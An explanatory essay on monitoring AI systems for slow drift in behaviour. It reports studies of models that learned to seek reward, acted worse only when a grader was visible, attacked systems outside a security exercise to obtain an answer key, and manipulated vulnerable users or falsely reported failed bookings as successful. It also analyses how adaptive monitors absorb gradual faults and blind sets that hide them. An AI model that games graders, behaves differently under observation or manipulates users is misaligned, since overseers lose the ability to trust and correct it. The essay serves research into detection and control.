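Honesty is a difficult trait to use for this measurement, because documents about honesty may make a model more honest regardless of what they say about the grader. Højmark and colleagues first made the measurement with three choices of coding style that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks. They used four checkpoints and 14 tests, and set the grader against each of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training in all three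 pairings. In pairings without the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents.

They also tried the method on models with a known disposition. It mostly identified whom a model had learned to please, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. In a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, the average gap for one style choice was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

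This is fairly strong evidence that reward-seeking grew in the o3 run, but it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model could mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Future models may also recognise that beliefs have been planted.

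Monitoring the inputs would have given little warning in this case. OpenAI observed very few successful exploits of the reward during this stretch of training, so counting them would not have revealed the trend. The reward log would not have helped either, because models with different aims can earn the same rewards.

### A model that misbehaves when a grader is visible

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic deliberately trained a large model of the company's Opus class on 80 production environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring) where they knew cheating could earn a high score. They consider this a plausible substitute for a training run in which nobody had worked hard to prevent cheating.

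The model learned to cheat. In simulated security exercises, it attacked systems outside the exercise to obtain an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The checkpoint from which training began never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and offered no high reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, and they warn that ordinary behavioural evaluations would hardly reveal the problem.

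Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discussed the experiment, reports that the model did no worse than the regular one on alignment tasks without grading, and refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that they would grade the response and made a grader clearly visible, it did things it otherwise refused to do. A developer who ran the usual alignment tests at every checkpoint could therefore have seen almost no change over the whole run.

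The blog also discusses a suggestion by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist that habits of style carry over from graded training to ordinary use, while planned pursuit of a score does not. The evidence is mainly everyday experience with two models, but the suggestion also fits the model that Qi and colleagues trained and the goblins, which appeared in answers that the Nerdy reward had never covered. If it is right, ordinary tests can reveal drift in style but will miss much of the drift in planned behaviour.

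In this case, the team knew before training began that the environments were exploitable, so the inputs were more informative than the usual tests. In a commercial run, developers first have to find the flawed environments. The o3 run suggests that reward-seeking can grow even when developers see few successful exploits.

### Keeping the measurements comparable

Measurements from different checkpoints are comparable only if the instrument responds to the same thing each time. For a word-based detector, people can check this by reading a sample of texts from each checkpoint. To find 100 relevant texts in the example above, they would need to read about 1,000 at the start, when the true share is 10 per cent, and 500 at the end, when it is 20 per cent. With 100 relevant texts from each checkpoint, the standard error of the detector's hit rate would be 4 or 5 percentage points, easily small enough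 to notice a fall from 80 to 40 per cent.

A fixed reader from outside the run is a good way to measure readability. It always gives the same text the same score, so a change in the average must come from the texts. The results for Qwen depended heavily on the reader. Sibling models could follow the RLVR texts much more easily than the SFT ones, while outside readers showed almost no difference. The model in training would be a particularly poor choice, because it may learn to understand its own new language as that language develops. Developers who replace the reader during a run can score a sample of old texts with both readers to connect the two scales.

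A small, fixed reader may also fail to follow clear reasoning if the model learns to solve harder problems, so people still need to read some of the texts with low scores. The reader's score should not become part of the reward, because training would then raise it whether or not the text remained informative. Monitoring activations is a second method that does not depend on wording. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model had written nothing about it.

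When behaviour may depend on the grader, developers can run the same test under several conditions and chart how the results differ. Showing and hiding a grader would have exposed the model that Qi and colleagues trained, and reversing the grader's supposed preference exposed the change in o3. In an accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release.

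Someone still has to think of the right conditions to test. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution. Changing a model's beliefs also takes many fine-tuning runs. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint for the coding-style measurements alone, which is practical for a few checkpoints but not for every update.

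## Monitors that recalibrate themselves and absorb slow drift

An alarm limit that suits one month may not suit the next. Suppose a company scores every answer from its chatbot for flattery and wants an alarm for unusually high scores. In the school holidays, fewer people want homework help and more want to chat, so the scores rise although the model is the same. A fixed limit then produces so many false alarms that people stop reading them. Many monitors avoid this by adjusting their own limits. According to Petri's *Azure Monitor Adds Dynamic Thresholds to Detect Log Anomalies Without Manual Limits*, Microsoft gives much the same reason for offering adaptive limits in its monitoring software.

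Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, tested the idea on share prices. For each day they predicted a range for a stock's volatility, which the true value was supposed to miss 10 per cent of the time. With a fixed setting, the share of misses moved far from 10 per cent at times, for example for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. When software widened the range after every miss and narrowed it slightly after every hit, the share over any two years stayed as close to 10 per cent as chance would allow. (The four stocks they plot are ones, out of 12, on which the fixed setting clearly failed.)

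They also prove that the long-run share of misses will match the target whatever the data. With their settings, it has to be within 1.8 percentage points of the target after 10,000 predictions. If necessary, the software makes the range infinitely wide, so that nothing can fall outside it. Because the miss rate would end up on target for any series of prices, an on-target rate can't be evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

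### A slow fault and a steady alarm rate

A simpler rule of the same kind adjusts an alarm threshold $q_t$ directly. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the latest score is above the threshold and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+h\,(e_t-a)$$

where $a$ is the intended alarm rate and $h$ is the gain, which sets how fast the threshold adapts. An alarm raises the threshold by $h(1-a)$, and a step without an alarm lowers it by $ha$. This makes the monitor a second feedback loop, in which the alarm rate corresponds to the reactor's temperature and the threshold to its cooling.

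Now suppose the model becomes a little more flattering at every step, so that the average score rises by $c$. The threshold keeps up only if it also rises by $c$ per step. If a share $r$ of the steps produce an alarm, the threshold rises by $h(r-a)$ per step on average, and setting this equal to $c$ gives

$$r=a+\frac{c}{h}$$

This formula does not include the total size of the fault. With $h=0.05$, $a=0.05$ and $c=0.001$, the alarm rate rises from 5 to 7 per cent and stays there while the fault grows without limit. The table compares this with a fixed threshold, for normally distributed scores measured in standard deviations.

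| Steps since the drift began | Rise in the average score | Alarm rate with a fixed threshold | Alarm rate with the adaptive threshold | Position of the adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 13% | 7% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 26% | 7% | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 64% | 7% | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 5 | nearly 100% | 7% | 6.5 |

Even with an alarm at every step, the threshold would rise by only $h(1-a)$ per step, or 0.0475 here. If the drift is faster than that, the threshold falls behind and the alarm sounds almost continuously.

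*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) proves that the formula and this boundary are exact for the rule above, provided the noise is independent from step to step and can take any value. In simulations with the same gain and an intended alarm rate of 10 per cent, the predicted alarm rate for a drift of 0.001 per step was 12 per cent, and the measured rate was 12.00 per cent. The excess of 2 percentage points is the same as in the example because it depends only on $c/h$. At the boundary, which was a drift of 0.045 per step in these simulations, the measured alarm rate was 99.99 per cent.

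Atarmla calls this the absorption boundary, but a drift just below it would be hard to miss. In the example, a drift of 0.01 per step, about a fifth of the boundary, would already raise the alarm rate to 25 per cent. People overlook drifts that raise the rate by only a few percentage points.

Commercial software has the same weakness. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* describes alerts that calculate their limits from the last 10 days of data, and warns that slow changes probably won't trigger them.

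### The number of alarms a fault can cause

Only alarms raise the threshold, so its movement shows how many there have been. Adding up the rule over any period gives

$$\sum_t (e_t-a)=\frac{q_{\text{end}}-q_{\text{start}}}{h}$$

The left side is the number of alarms beyond the expected number. If a fault raises all later scores by $\delta$, the threshold eventually rises by $\delta$ too, so the fault causes about $\delta/h$ extra alarms in total, however long it lasts. Atarmla calls this total the evidence budget. With $h=0.05$, a jump of two standard deviations causes 40 extra alarms, after which the rate returns to normal. In the simulations, this formula gave the exact count in every run when the jump was a multiple of $h$, and was otherwise off by less than one alarm.

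A slow fault that reaches the same size has the same budget but spreads it over a longer time. In one simulation with an intended alarm rate of 10 per cent, a sudden fault of four standard deviations briefly raised the rate to 26 per cent. A gradual fault twice as large never raised it above 14 per cent.

Adding up the alarms still reveals the drift. Over 10,000 steps, the drift in the example causes nearly 200 alarms on top of the expected 500. As with the reactor's outputs, the corrections normally keep the total from varying much. By Atarmla's formula, the total's standard deviation over any long period is about 3 alarms, whereas independent alarms would give 22 over 10,000 steps.

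Detecting this drift at three standard deviations takes about 460 steps with the correct formula and about 1,070 if we treat the alarms as independent. For a drift a tenth as fast, it takes roughly 4,600 steps with the correct formula and 107,000 if we assume independence. Atarmla ran both calculations on the same simulated scores, with a drift that added 1.2 points to the alarm rate. The correct one detected the drift in all 40 runs and the other in none. Neither gave a false alarm when there was no drift.

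### Drift that no test of the scores can find

These calculations assume that nothing harmless moves the scores, but a monitor needs to adapt only if something does. Suppose changes in who uses the chatbot can raise or lower the average score by up to 0.001 per step, and the company wants few alarms from any such change. There are then two ways in which the average score could rise by 0.001 per step:

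- The users become chattier, which raises the scores by 0.001 per step, and the model stays the same.
- The users become more businesslike, which lowers the scores by 0.001 per step, while the model's growing flattery raises them by 0.002.

The scores are the same in both cases, so a test that rarely raises an alarm in the first will rarely raise one in the second. More data does not help. Even after 10,000 steps, when the flattery has added 20 standard deviations to the scores, the test is no more likely to raise an alarm than if the model had not changed.

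Atarmla proves this for any test that must tolerate harmless drift of up to $v$ per step in either direction. Every fault that moves by at most $2v$ per step can be hidden in this way, whatever its final size. These faults form the test's blind set.

If $v$ comes from real knowledge of the users, the blind set is unavoidable for any test that tolerates their harmless changes. But $v$ can also come from the monitor's own settings. Suppose the company treats an alarm rate within 2 percentage points of the target as normal, and then requires every other test to tolerate whatever passes. With $h=0.05$, a drift of 0.001 per step passes, so the tests are blind to faults of up to 0.002 per step. Nobody has checked whether harmless changes are ever that fast. Atarmla calls such a blind set "manufactured" because it follows from the choice of $h$.

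A smaller gain shrinks the blind set but makes harmless changes cause more false alarms. With $h=0.01$, the tolerated speed falls to 0.0002 per step, and a harmless jump of two standard deviations causes 200 false alarms instead of 40.

The theorem describes the worst case. A fault of twice the tolerated speed stays hidden only if a harmless change happens to oppose it at full speed, and Atarmla accepts that if such coincidences are rare, detection may be possible on average. The theorem also covers only tests that use the scores. If the company also scored answers to a fixed set of prompts, it could tell the two cases apart, because a change in the users would not affect those scores.

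### Simulated robots with drifting sensors

Atarmla cites the experiments in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) as an example of this kind of absorption, though they support a somewhat different conclusion. Hong used reinforcement learning to train agents that control four simulated robots. A separate network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and a monitor checked for unusually large prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount at every step until the episode ended at step 1,000.

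Hong tried three families of detector. One followed a smoothed average of the prediction error, another followed the error's variance, and the third compared individual errors with the largest normal ones. Each condition had 80 episodes. With all three, the share of episodes with an alarm rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of drift speeds. This threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For the HalfCheetah robot, it was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step with the first detector. The size of the prediction network made almost no difference.

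None of these detectors adapted, since they all compared the errors with a baseline from before the drift. This counts against Atarmla's argument that the formulas for adaptive monitors explain why drift below the threshold was, as Hong describes it, absorbed into normal variation. A simpler explanation is that the episodes were too short. The drift lasted at most 700 steps, so at 0.0003 per step the readings were off by at most 0.21 at the end, and the same alarm might have sounded in a longer episode.

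Some drifts made Hopper, a one-legged robot, fall before any detector raised an alarm. When the error grew by 0.05 per step, Hopper fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. A fixed threshold does not prevent falls that happen before detection. However, this drift was fast and Hopper was fragile, falling in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift.

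All the detectors also missed an error that swung up and down. Hong considers this a basic limit of monitoring by prediction error, but the comparison with growing errors is uneven. At the highest setting, the swinging error never exceeded 0.5, while a growing error would have reached 350 in a full episode.

A CUSUM chart did no better, because it gave false alarms in more than 95 per cent of cases without drift. Hong attributes this to prediction errors that vary over time even in normal operation. People use adaptive monitors to handle this kind of variation.

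### Choosing what else to measure

If the scores alone cannot separate a fault from a harmless change, the monitor needs other information to do so. Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, compared several choices in an artificial feedback loop built from real sales records. A small model predicted prices, and its predictions altered the next round's records. Before updating the model, Zaichyk measured how much its error differed between the old and new records.

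Each monitor sorted the records into categories and measured how far the shares had moved since the last round:

$$d=2\arccos\sum_j\sqrt{p_j\,q_j}$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of category $j$ before and after. The distance is zero if no share has changed, and about 0.20 if two equal categories become 60 and 40 per cent.

A monitor of the model's predictions alone retained some of the signal. Its distances had a rank correlation of about 0.27 with the changes in the model's error, where 1 would mean that both rank the rounds in the same order. Monitors that added at least two of order quantity, unit cost and sales channel reached 0.62 to 0.64. Because the altered records are part of the loop's input, this small experiment supports joint monitoring. However, it used only one dataset and a made-up form of feedback, and it did not test a language model.

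Leaving unit cost out of the monitor gave a small and inconsistent advantage. Over whole runs, the monitor without cost explained about 85 per cent of the variation in the average change in error, compared with about 80 per cent for the monitor with every variable. From round to round, the monitor with every variable did slightly better. Even a small advantage from leaving out cost is surprising, because cost was one of the variables that the feedback altered.

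One reason Zaichyk gives is that extra variables spread the same records over more categories. With 8,000 records in each round, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.05 between two rounds if there are 10 categories, and about 0.35 if there are 500. A real shift of 0.20 is obvious with 10 categories but much harder to see with 500.

### Three remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to log the threshold and chart it, which requires only one stored number per step. In the example, the threshold's normal standard deviation is about 0.11, so the drift moves it by three standard deviations within about 500 steps, while the alarm rate still looks almost normal. Finding out why the threshold moved takes people much more time, since holiday traffic can raise it as much as a more flattering model can. The log therefore does not remove the blind set, but it shows when to look for other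 evidence.

Another option is to run a second monitor whose reference data never change, so that drifted scores can't become part of the baseline. Some statistical tests for drift rank each new score among all the scores so far, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how this weakens them. Suppose a test has seen 1,000 normal scores, and every score after that is higher than all of them. The first new score ranks at the top. After 1,000 new scores, a typical new score is only at the 75th percentile of the pool, and after 9,000 it is at the 55th, which looks normal.

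A frozen reference has statistical drawbacks. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) proves that a fixed-size reference sample limits the power of every test that makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores. Some tests also detect shifts more slowly the longer they have been running. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* reports that the median delay of one frozen-reference test grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal scores, and proposes a version meant to respond faster.

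The larger drawback of a frozen monitor is that the false alarms return. It responds to every lasting change, including the school holidays, and its alarm does not show which changes matter. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that a common family of shift tests cannot in general tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. In one of its experiments, only a small fraction of the tests detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10 per cent. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a compromise that adapts to mild changes in a model's inputs and raises an alarm when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. For a chatbot, it seems reasonable to use the adaptive monitor for daily alarms and to check the frozen one once a month or before each release.

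Developers can also cap a monitor's total adaptation, as standards for smoke detectors already do. As dirt raises the sensor's reading, a detector may compensate by becoming less sensitive, but the standards that IFSEC Global quotes do not let compensation raise the response threshold above 1.6 times its initial value. They also limit how fast it may compensate, because a detector that adapts too quickly may respond very poorly to a slowly developing fire.

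In the flattery example, suppose the threshold may rise by at most two standard deviations. It reaches this cap after about 2,200 steps and then behaves like a fixed threshold. The alarm rate climbs to 26 per cent by step 3,000 and 64 per cent by step 4,000, instead of staying at 7 per cent. The drift is then hard to overlook, but it is already large. A lower cap would reveal the drift sooner, but harmless changes would also reach it more often, and each time somebody would have to investigate and reset the threshold. If people routinely reset it without investigating, the threshold can again rise with the drift, despite the cap.

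All three remedies need some way to decide whether a change is harmful. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses fresh labels for this. Its software has a random sample of recent cases labelled with the correct answers, then calculates an upper limit for the current error rate. If the limit is too high, the model is no longer allowed to answer on its own, and the software can call for retraining or a return to an earlier version. The labels cost money and arrive late. A single check needs about 600 of them, by a standard formula, for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and repeated checks need more. The method also assumes that each case has a correct answer, so before it could be used for flattery, the labellers would have to agree on how much flattery is too much.

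## The 2025 GPT-4o update and the problem of an uncertain target

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The change came in a single update, which OpenAI reversed within days, so it was not slow drift. The case is still relevant because OpenAI had several measures of a good update and they gave conflicting results for this one, and a developer has to settle what the target is before it can say that a model has drifted from it.

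### How the update passed its tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and an extra reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and has not published the rewards or their weights.

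Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the old rewards take 0.75 points off an answer for each unit of flattery, and that each of three such changes gives back 0.3 points per unit. Any one change leaves a penalty of 0.45, so training still discourages flattery, but all three together produce a reward of 0.15. Testing each change separately would miss this reversal, but developers could find it before training by scoring pairs of flattering and plain answers with the combined reward.

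OpenAI tested the finished update in offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares a small group of users given the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* adds, citing four employees, that users were more likely to come back every day. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.

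Some expert testers had doubts about the model, but accounts of what they said differ. OpenAI writes that the testers found the model slightly off and worried about its tone, but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for tone found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and launched the update.

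The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to The Decoder, that version also had sycophancy problems, so restoring this baseline still left the model short of the target behaviour.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, describes the intended target. The company starts from its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach models how to apply it. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but the ratings sometimes favoured it. The update therefore moved the model away from the Model Spec and towards what users rewarded in the moment. OpenAI also concedes that no single default personality can suit all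 of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

### Four kinds of target

Let $b_t$ be the model's behaviour at step $t$, measured on some scale, and $\tau_t$ the target on the same scale. The error is behaviour minus target, and it can change for two reasons:

$$e_t=b_t-\tau_t,\qquad e_t-e_0=(b_t-b_0)-(\tau_t-\tau_0)$$

Either the behaviour or the target has moved, and how well developers can tell which depends on what they know about $\tau_t$. Suppose behaviour drifts upwards by 0.01 per step and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

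If developers know the target, such as the correct answer to a sum, they can subtract it from every measurement. Fitting a straight line to the differences then gives three-standard-deviation evidence of drift after about 22 steps. This still works if the target changes on a known date, because developers can subtract the new value from then on.

A target may also be fixed but uncertain. Perhaps there is a right amount of reassurance for a worried user, but developers have estimated it from one set of ratings and are off by an unknown constant. This error is the same at every step, so it cancels out in any comparison over time, and developers can still detect the drift after about 22 steps. However, they cannot tell whether the drift is harmful. If the estimate is 1 unit too low and the model began at the estimate, the first hundred steps of drift bring it closer to the true target.

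People also revise their targets. Suppose developers keep asking what users want, and the answer takes a random step up or down each time, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After $n$ steps the drift has added $0.01\,n$ to the gap between behaviour and target, while the revisions have typically changed it by $0.1\sqrt n$. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{0.01\,n}{0.1\sqrt n}=0.1\sqrt n$$

The ratio reaches 3 at $n=900$, when the behaviour has moved by 9 units and the target has typically moved by 3. A drift half as fast would take 3,600 steps. Asking more users at each step does not help, because it reduces only the sampling error, while the answer itself still changes over time.

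The worst case is when the model influences the target. If people get used to each increase in flattery and come to want exactly that much, the target estimate also rises by 0.01 per step. The gap then has no trend, so no number of steps is enough to detect the drift from it.

| Target | Steps to three-standard-deviation evidence of drift | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 22 | nothing about the target |
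| Fixed, with a constant error in the estimate | 22 | whether the drift is harmful |
| Revised at random by people | 900 | what caused earlier, smaller changes in the gap |
| Fully follows the model | never | whether there is any drift from what people would otherwise want |

People's standards may also follow the model with a delay. If they close a tenth of the gap at every step, the gap settles at $0.01/0.1$, or 0.1. Someone who knew that the gap would average exactly zero without drift could still detect the drift by averaging over about 900 steps. But a small, constant gap looks just like a constant error in the estimate, and few developers could rule out such an error.

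### Standards that change during grading

People can revise their standards for a good output within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who use language models at work decide what counts as a good output. The model had to find up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in each of 100 tweets. The participants graded outputs and listed their criteria, and a tool turned the criteria into automatic checks.

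Grading outputs changed participants' criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. For example, two of them at first rejected any answer containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns.

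Relaxing the rule like that can look like progress. If 60 per cent of answers contain only proper nouns and another 25 per cent contain mostly proper nouns, the pass rate rises from 60 to 85 per cent although the model is the same. This is also a small example of a target that follows the model, since the participants relaxed the rule in response to its output.

Consistent grades also do not prove that a grader's standard has stayed the same. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output only to stay consistent with earlier grades. A record of those grades would show no change even though the participant's judgement had changed.

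The study was small, and participants worked on one task for at most 40 minutes, so it does not show how far standards move over months of training. But it casts doubt on whether developers can write down the full target before they see any outputs. One participant said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

### Preferences that a model can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder problem of an AI system whose actions change what people want. It represents a person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions as a state $\theta$, and gives each state its own reward function $R_\theta$. The same action can therefore earn a different reward after the person changes.

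In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them, so the first one earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one earns +100. Whether the system should show them depends on which of Bob's preferences count. Two possible objectives are

$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\qquad U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

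where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the system's action. The real-time objective judges each action by what Bob wants at that moment. Converting him pays off from the third step, so a system that plans at least that far ahead will do it. A chart of his satisfaction would show one bad reading followed by lasting approval.

The initial objective scores everything by what Bob wanted at the start, which protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and try to convert him back if he changes his mind.

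Carroll and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone may not determine the right objective. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with exercise classes, which Bob hates at first and later enjoys, the numbers could stay exactly the same, but many people would approve of the influence. Any statistical test that uses only the rewards must give the same result in both cases. Even unlimited data cannot determine which objective is right, because that depends on a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

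"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives. Each one either allows undesirable influence in some example or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. The examples are tiny, and the analysis assumes that everyone's reward functions are known. In practice, developers would have to estimate those functions as well as choose an objective.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if flattery is like clickbait, which people click on at first but come to distrust. But it could make things worse if flattery is like Bob's conspiracy theories, which become more rewarding once he has changed. Ratings alone are unlikely to show which comparison better describes users.

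Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, trained it with the users' positive and negative ratings as the reward, and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had been through safety training.

In one task, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The model therefore directly influenced the source of the reward, although Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic. In another task, a booking tool failed and users could not see the error message. The model learned to claim that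 the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip, which influenced what users knew but not necessarily what they wanted.

In a third experiment, which is more relevant to monitoring, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain about ten of them, so an average over all users would hardly change.

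Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial increase in either. Mixing safety data into the training improved the test results but did not reduce the harmful behaviour by much. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, so the experiments do not show how common such behaviour is with real people. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users who give such ratings would be enough to cause it.

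### Whether feedback can replace a perfect starting point

Some researchers are more optimistic about feedback. Beren Millidge's blog post *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (2025) is about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Many people worry that a small error in the first system's values would grow with every round. Millidge compares this to aiming a rocket at Mars and never steering it after launch, so that a tiny error in the launch angle becomes a miss of millions of kilometres. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they measure and correct their course on the way.

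The reactor's correction rule supports the comparison. Here developers remove a share $k$ of the gap between the behaviour and their estimate $\hat\tau$ of the target at each step:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t-k\,(b_t-\hat\tau)$$

With $k=0.2$, a model that starts 10 units from the estimate is less than 0.1 units from it after 21 steps, so the starting point hardly matters. Developers also don't need a detailed model of the system, as long as their corrections push in the right direction.

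Millidge writes that this also requires tests that cover most of the ways a system's values can change, reliable ways to correct each change, a definition of the target, and a measure of the distance from it. The tests must be fast compared with the self-improvement, because delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable. Under the rule above, corrections based on readings seven steps old still bring the model to the estimate, but with readings eight steps old, the model overshoots the estimate by more on each swing. Millidge suggests pausing the system after each round until the tests are complete.

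Feedback only brings the behaviour to $\hat\tau$, however. If the estimate is 1 unit off, so is the final behaviour, and a longer run makes no difference. The result is worse if the estimate follows the model:

$$\hat\tau_{t+1}=\hat\tau_t+\alpha\,(b_t-\hat\tau_t)$$

Behaviour and estimate then meet somewhere in between, at

$$\frac{\alpha\,b_0+k\,\hat\tau_0}{\alpha+k}$$

With $k=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.1$, a model that starts 10 units above the original target ends 3.3 units above it. The measured error still goes to zero, and does so faster than with a fixed estimate, because it shrinks by 30 per cent per step instead of 20. The model's final position again depends on its starting point, and the faster convergence could easily be mistaken for better control.

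A commenter on Millidge's post raised a related objection, that the target for AI alignment is very vague and nobody can reliably measure how far a model is from it. With such a measure, they argued, developers could adjust the parameters directly and would not need control theory. That goes a little too far, because a test that takes weeks can be useful for checking a model but impractical as a training signal. But the commenter is right that measurement is the hard part, and a controller cannot make up for misleading feedback. Optimising an imperfect measure also tends to make it less accurate, as with an over-optimised reward model.

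Other commenters doubted the comparison with spaceflight. Engineers know the physics of a rocket, but nobody knows the equivalent for self-improvement. Control theory often deals with quantities that change smoothly, while an AI system might suddenly gain a new ability and change its behaviour. Another commenter argued that Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists as expecting a small initial error to grow. According to this commenter, they expect the first system to have the wrong goals already and to accept correction only while it is too weak to resist. Feedback would then appear to work until the system became strong enough to resist it. The Mars comparison does not cover this case, because a rocket does not react to the people who steer it.

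Perrier argues more broadly for using formal control theory in AI alignment. Much of the existing evidence consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to compare or generalise, so Perrier proposes an Alignment Control Stack of ten layers, from hardware through training and outputs up to society. Researchers would state what they can measure and adjust at each layer and, ideally, prove limits on that layer's behaviour that the layer above could rely on.

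In Perrier's toy model, the controller chooses its updates to minimise the expected total of three penalties. The first is the squared distance between the measured score and its target $y^*$, the second rises with the size of the parameters, and the third rises with the size of the updates. Because the controller receives only the noisy score, it uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. In this simplified system, combining the filter with the controller's update rule gives the lowest possible expected total.

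The proof takes as given the target $y^*$, which Perrier describes as defined by policy, such as a maximum toxicity score. If the policy is wrong, the controller is optimal for the wrong target. Perrier's toy model also includes a second controller that edits the output slightly to bring it closer to $y^*$. Anyone using this second controller would have to log its edits, like the reactor operator's hand adjustments.

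Perrier replies that the objection about imperfect measures applies to every method that optimises something, and that robust control can allow for uncertainty. Robust control can do this within limits. If people agree only that the right rate of flattery lies between 2 and 10 per cent, aiming for 6 per cent guarantees an error of at most 4 percentage points. This is a sensible choice, but it does not reduce the disagreement, and the guarantee fails if the true target lies outside the range or moves out of it.

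### Partial answers

Developers can separate a change in behaviour from a change in standards by keeping old answers and having people grade them again. Let $m_t(A_s)$ be the share of the answers from time $s$ that raters at time $t$ consider too flattering. The change in the measured share since the start is

$$m_t(A_t)-m_0(A_0)=\big[m_t(A_t)-m_t(A_0)\big]+\big[m_t(A_0)-m_0(A_0)\big]$$

The first bracket compares new and old answers by today's standard. The second shows how the standard for the old answers has changed.

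Suppose raters object to 10 per cent of a model's answers as too flattering at launch, and to 10 per cent of its new answers a year later. When they grade the launch answers again, mixed in with the new ones, they object to only 4 per cent of the launch answers. By today's standard, the share of answers that are too flattering has risen by 6 percentage points, but the objection rate stayed at 10 per cent because the raters became more tolerant. With 1,000 answers of each age, the standard error of the 6-point difference is about 1.1 points.

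This requires raters who do not remember their earlier grades, since some people deliberately stay consistent. It also works better as a measurement than as a training target, because training every future model to satisfy the launch grades would lock in the preferences of that time, as the initial objective does with Bob's. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy ways of thinking because he approved of them when it learned his preferences.

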